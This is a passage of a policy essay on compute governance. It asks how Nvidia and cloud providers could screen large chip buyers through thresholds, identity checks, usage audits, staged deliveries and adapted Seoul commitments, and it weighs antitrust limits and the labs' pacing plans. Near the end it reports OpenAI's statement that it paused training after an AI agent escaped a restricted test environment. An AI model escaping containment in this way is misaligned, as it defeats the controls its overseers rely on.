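A cloud company could apply this threshold without looking at customers' data, because it bills by the chip-hour. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, an H100 does 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the threshold comes to about 14 million chip-hours. A customer with 29,000 H100s would reach it in 20 days, while a customer with 300 would need more than five years. Egan and Heim expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or far above it. They suggest warnings at 50% and 80%, which the larger customer would reach on days 10 and 16. If the company hadn't finished its checks by day 20, it would cut off the customer's access.

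| Question | Egan and Heim's answer |
|---|---|
| Who does the checking? | The cloud company, under a new unit in the Commerce Department |
| Whom does it check? | Customers near or above the threshold, and anyone to whom they sublet the compute |
| What does it record? | The customer's directors and owners, the general purpose of the work, usage over time, and each decision to grant or refuse access |
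| Whom does it tell? | The government, if the customer fits a "high-risk" profile |

The profile could include a place on a sanctions list, strong ties to a country of concern, unclear funding, or a request for far more compute than today's best models need. Megaspeed, whose imports far exceeded its cash, would have met the funding criterion. But a laboratory with well-known American owners and an ordinary order wouldn't meet any of these criteria, even if it tested its models carelessly. Egan and Heim propose that cloud companies should have to ask about safe development only if the government makes it compulsory.

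The history of American bank reporting rules suggests how such a scheme could fail. Regulators didn't enforce the rules from 1972 to 1985, and compliance was low until they fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Customers also learned to split their cash into deposits below the $10,000 reporting threshold. An AI developer could likewise split its work among several cloud companies.

### Cloud companies as intermediaries

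In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues propose four jobs for cloud companies: protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers tell them, and cutting off customers who break the rules. They compare cloud companies to airlines, which check passengers' identities for governments and sometimes refuse to let them board.

Suppose a laboratory tells its cloud company that it trained five models, each too small to fall under a reporting rule. The company could check this claim against how its machines were used. Heim and colleagues think cloud companies could probably detect large-scale training and estimate its size, mostly with data they already have. But they couldn't check what data the laboratory used, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without seeing its code and data.

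The American version of this scheme relied on Biden's order on AI, which Trump has revoked. But a cloud company can write safety conditions into its terms of service without a law. Heim and colleagues would also cover companies that train AI on their own machines, so the checks would apply to Google's own training as well as its customers'.

Both papers favor controls on cloud access over controls on chip sales, partly because a cloud company can end a customer's access at any time.

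### Proposals that reach chip sellers

Egan and Heim considered extending their scheme to companies that supply hardware, and thought this would probably require a new order from the president. They also mention a proposal from Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI start-up Inflection, that the United States limit sales of its best chips to buyers who agree to minimum standards. This comes close to a safety condition on chip sales, although the government would set it rather than Nvidia.

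In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald proposed a procedure for companies that export chips. For sales that BIS considers high-risk, the seller would compare the buyer with five government lists, verify who ultimately owns it and resolve any warning signs. The seller would then confirm these steps on a standard form and send it to BIS. A seller that had signed the form would find it hard to claim later that nobody had asked it to check the buyer. The form wouldn't cover how the buyer tests its models, but Nvidia could add that to its own checks.

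### Translating the Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments concern models, but most of them have a reasonable equivalent for chips.

| What a developer promises | What a chip seller could promise |
|---|---|
| Assess a model's risks before releasing it and, as appropriate, before and during training | Before a large sale, find out who will use the chips, whether they will train a frontier model and how they will test it |
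| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Set an order size that triggers a review, and list the findings that would rule out a sale |
| Keep the risk below the thresholds | Add contract terms, deliver in stages or require monitoring |
| Don't develop or deploy the model if the risk stays too high | Don't ship the chips, or hold back later deliveries |
| Report publicly and explain the role of outsiders | Publish the policy and the number of orders reviewed, delayed and refused, and name the auditor |

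The thresholds are the hardest part to adapt to chip sales. A chip seller has no model to test, so it would have to base them on the amount of compute and the buyer's conduct. For example, Nvidia could review any order with enough chips to perform 10^26 operations in 100 days, or about 12,600 B200s.

At the earlier assumed price of $40,000 a chip, Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the October quarter could have included at most about 210 such orders. Far fewer buyers would need review, because the largest buy many times this amount.

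Nvidia would have to add up each buyer's orders over a year or so, including those placed through server makers. Otherwise a buyer could avoid a review by splitting a large purchase into three orders of 10,000 chips each. Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's chips was reportedly 50,000 short, so the company may need better records before it can do this.

### Two orders for 30,000 chips

Suppose Nvidia receives two orders, each for 30,000 B200s. One comes from a well-known laboratory that has published a safety framework and will use the chips itself. The other comes from an American neocloud that hasn't said who will rent them.

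Each order costs about $1.2 billion, fills 417 racks and draws about 58 megawatts. Either buyer could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 42 days. Both data centres are in Texas, so Nvidia needs no export licence, and its new rule on location checks for foreign neoclouds doesn't apply.

### Publishing a policy on large sales

The least demanding commitment would be to publish a document explaining which orders Nvidia reviews, what it asks buyers and who can stop a sale. Publishing it wouldn't by itself change either order. Nvidia could meet the commitment with a policy of not asking laboratories about safety.

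Outsiders could compare a published policy with what Nvidia does. If Nvidia had promised to inspect every new cloud partner's site, it would have struggled to explain how it approved Megaspeed in four days. An American company that ignores its own published policy may also face claims that it misled investors.

Buyers might object that the reports would reveal trade secrets. With only a few dozen large buyers, even "one order refused" could let competitors guess which company Nvidia had turned away. Under the Seoul text, which AGORA reproduces, signatories can keep sensitive commercial information out of their public reports if publishing it would do disproportionate harm, but they should still share the details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Nvidia could publish yearly totals and give the buyers' names to the Commerce Department.

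### Checking large buyers

The laboratory would pass an identity check within days, but Nvidia would learn almost nothing from it, because it is already well known who runs the laboratory and what it does.

The check would be much more useful for the neocloud. Nvidia could ask who owns it, where the $1.2 billion came from, whether it has arranged 58 megawatts of power, and which tenants will use more than 12,600 chips. A neocloud with no tenants yet could promise to check the large ones when they arrive and report any problems.

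A careless developer with good paperwork would still get through. So would a tenant who rented 6,000 chips from each of five neoclouds, since no neocloud would see the total of 30,000. The neoclouds could compare customer lists, but American competition law may restrict how rivals share such information. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the names their lists share without revealing the rest. They also want the competition authorities to publish guidance, as those authorities have done for companies that share information about cyberattacks.

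The neocloud might refuse to show Nvidia its list of tenants, because Nvidia invests in other neoclouds. An independent auditor could read the list instead and tell Nvidia only whether the tenants had passed.

Resale is harder to deal with. Nvidia could require the neocloud to give notice before selling any chips and to impose the same conditions on the next owner. An honest company would comply, but after two or three sales Nvidia would have no contract with whoever held the chips.

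### Requiring a safety framework

Nvidia could also require a published safety framework from anyone who trains a frontier model on its chips. The laboratory already has one, and California's SB 53 requires one from large developers. Nvidia's requirement would make more difference to developers that the state laws don't cover, such as a well-funded start-up with little revenue.

The neocloud doesn't train models, so it would have to pass the requirement on to its tenants. For example, it could refuse to rent more than 12,600 chips for frontier training to a developer without a framework. This would restrict a tenant that had never written down what it would do with a dangerous model, but not one that had copied a competitor's framework and ignored it.

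Somebody would also have to judge the frameworks' contents, which is harder than checking whether a framework exists. METR looks for nine common elements, such as thresholds for dangerous abilities and plans for when to run tests. In its December 2025 comparison, six of the twelve frameworks had all nine: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nvidia's had five, so Nvidia would have to improve its own framework before it could credibly demand all nine from customers.

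The low scores that Stelling, Murray and colleagues gave most frameworks suggest that even one with all nine elements may be weak. Checking whether a laboratory follows its framework is even harder, because someone has to see its models and talk to its staff. Nvidia is a poor choice for this because it owns shares in some laboratories and builds its own models. Nvidia or the laboratory could pay an independent evaluator to do it instead.

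### Requiring proof of how buyers use the chips

A more demanding commitment would make buyers prove what kind of work their chips did. The neocloud already has much of the evidence in its billing records. In 100 days, 30,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. If the records accounted for only 50 million, an auditor would know to ask about the other 22 million. The chips could have been idle or broken during those hours, or they could have been used for a hidden training run of up to 7 × 10^25 operations.

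The records could also expose a false description. If a tenant said it was rendering films, but its chips worked in step for six weeks, the neocloud would have good reason to doubt that description.

Usage records would be less informative about the laboratory, which openly trains large models. They would confirm how much it trained but, for the reasons Heim and colleagues give, not whether it ran its safety tests, so a laboratory that trained what it said it would could skip the tests and still pass.

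The objection about trade secrets is strongest here. The size and timing of a training run can reveal a laboratory's plans, and Nvidia has commercial ties to that laboratory's competitors. An auditor could again receive the records instead of Nvidia. Chips might one day produce proofs that reveal nothing about the model, but the designs are unfinished.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses a different approach, designing chips that run finished models well but are too inefficient to train new ones. A neocloud whose tenants only wanted to run chatbots could buy these chips and would have much less to prove. Existing chips don't meet this standard. Even the H20, which is slow at training, can train models if enough of them are used together.

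### Withholding supply

All the requirements on buyers depend partly on whether Nvidia is willing to withhold chips. If a neocloud knows Nvidia will ship the order anyway, it has little reason to name its tenants.

Nvidia could withhold part of an order rather than all of it. It might send the laboratory 10,000 chips first and the other 20,000 once evaluators confirmed that the laboratory had run its promised tests. With 10,000 chips, a run of 10^26 operations would take 126 days instead of 42, so the laboratory would have a strong reason to finish the tests. But the laboratory could still train the model, and it probably has other chips.

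Refusing to sell to the neocloud until it named its large tenants might work better, since most neoclouds depend on Nvidia. Once the chips were delivered, Nvidia could withhold only what it hadn't yet provided, such as the next generation of chips or its engineers' help.

If Nvidia alone made such a promise, a laboratory it refused could use Google's TPUs instead, and a neocloud it refused could buy from AMD. An agreement among chipmakers would prevent this, but it would probably be illegal. American law generally lets a company choose its own customers, although a dominant company takes a legal risk if it refuses customers to weaken competitors. Courts are much stricter when companies agree to refuse a customer together.

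In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court ruled that the agreement was unlawful and would have been even if the copying were illegal. Nvidia, AMD and Google would therefore take a serious risk if they agreed with one another not to supply careless laboratories and relied on their good intentions as a defence.

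Each chipmaker could more safely decide on its own to follow a standard from a government or an outside body, though even that might attract accusations of collusion. When AI laboratories called for a slower pace in September 2026, David Sacks, who leads AI policy at the White House, accused them of wanting competition law suspended so they could form a cartel, according to *硅谷AI大厂踩刹车，英伟达和白宫先慌了* (艾小智, 2026).

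### Do the laboratories' pacing plans involve chip suppliers?

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the plan doesn't specify what the first limit is, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. As Constantin describes it, the plan gives chip suppliers no role.

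The measure OpenAI favours, perplexity, would also be hard for a chipmaker to use. Perplexity scores how well a model predicts text, and calculating it requires access to the model. Compute records could provide only indirect evidence. For example, if a laboratory reported an unremarkable score after a training run ten times larger than its last, evaluators would have reason to look more closely.

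Nvidia could also promise that a laboratory that pauses training for safety keeps its place in the queue for chips. This could reduce the competitive disadvantage of pausing. OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and that the pause put it at such a disadvantage.

Anthropic's plan involves chip suppliers slightly more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation based on five principles:

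- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- independent evaluators who work inside the laboratory
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors
- pacing the frontier

These duties fall mainly on developers. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also supports export controls on chips, backing the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts. Those bills deal with exports, so they wouldn't require Nvidia to ask an American laboratory about its tests.

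Amodei's first essay on pacing, from September, had more radical implications for Nvidia. According to 艾小智, it listed limits on training compute among the options to discuss. Cloud companies could help enforce such a limit by counting chip-hours, and Nvidia by identifying who had enough chips to exceed it. But Nvidia would be reluctant to help, because it has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to future supplies on the assumption that demand will keep growing, and a limit on training could leave it with supplies it no longer needs.

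### Has Nvidia answered?

Huang responded to the September proposals mainly by disputing the alarm behind them. He suggested that warnings about AI-driven cyberattacks also serve as a sales pitch (Hsiao, 2026, *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs*). He told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). He also challenged Amodei about his warnings at the White House (Stan, 2026, *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House*).

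Nvidia doesn't appear to have replied to the November proposals. It made an announcement on the same day as OpenAI, but the measures Stanciuc describes from it cover only export compliance, such as location checks and new compliance posts.

In August, Huang said laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, as Dina notes. In September, he said he wanted America to move as fast as possible, but without releasing unsafe products, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. Nvidia could act on both remarks without supporting a general slowdown. Before a large sale, it could ask a laboratory what would make it pause training or hold back a model, and who would decide.
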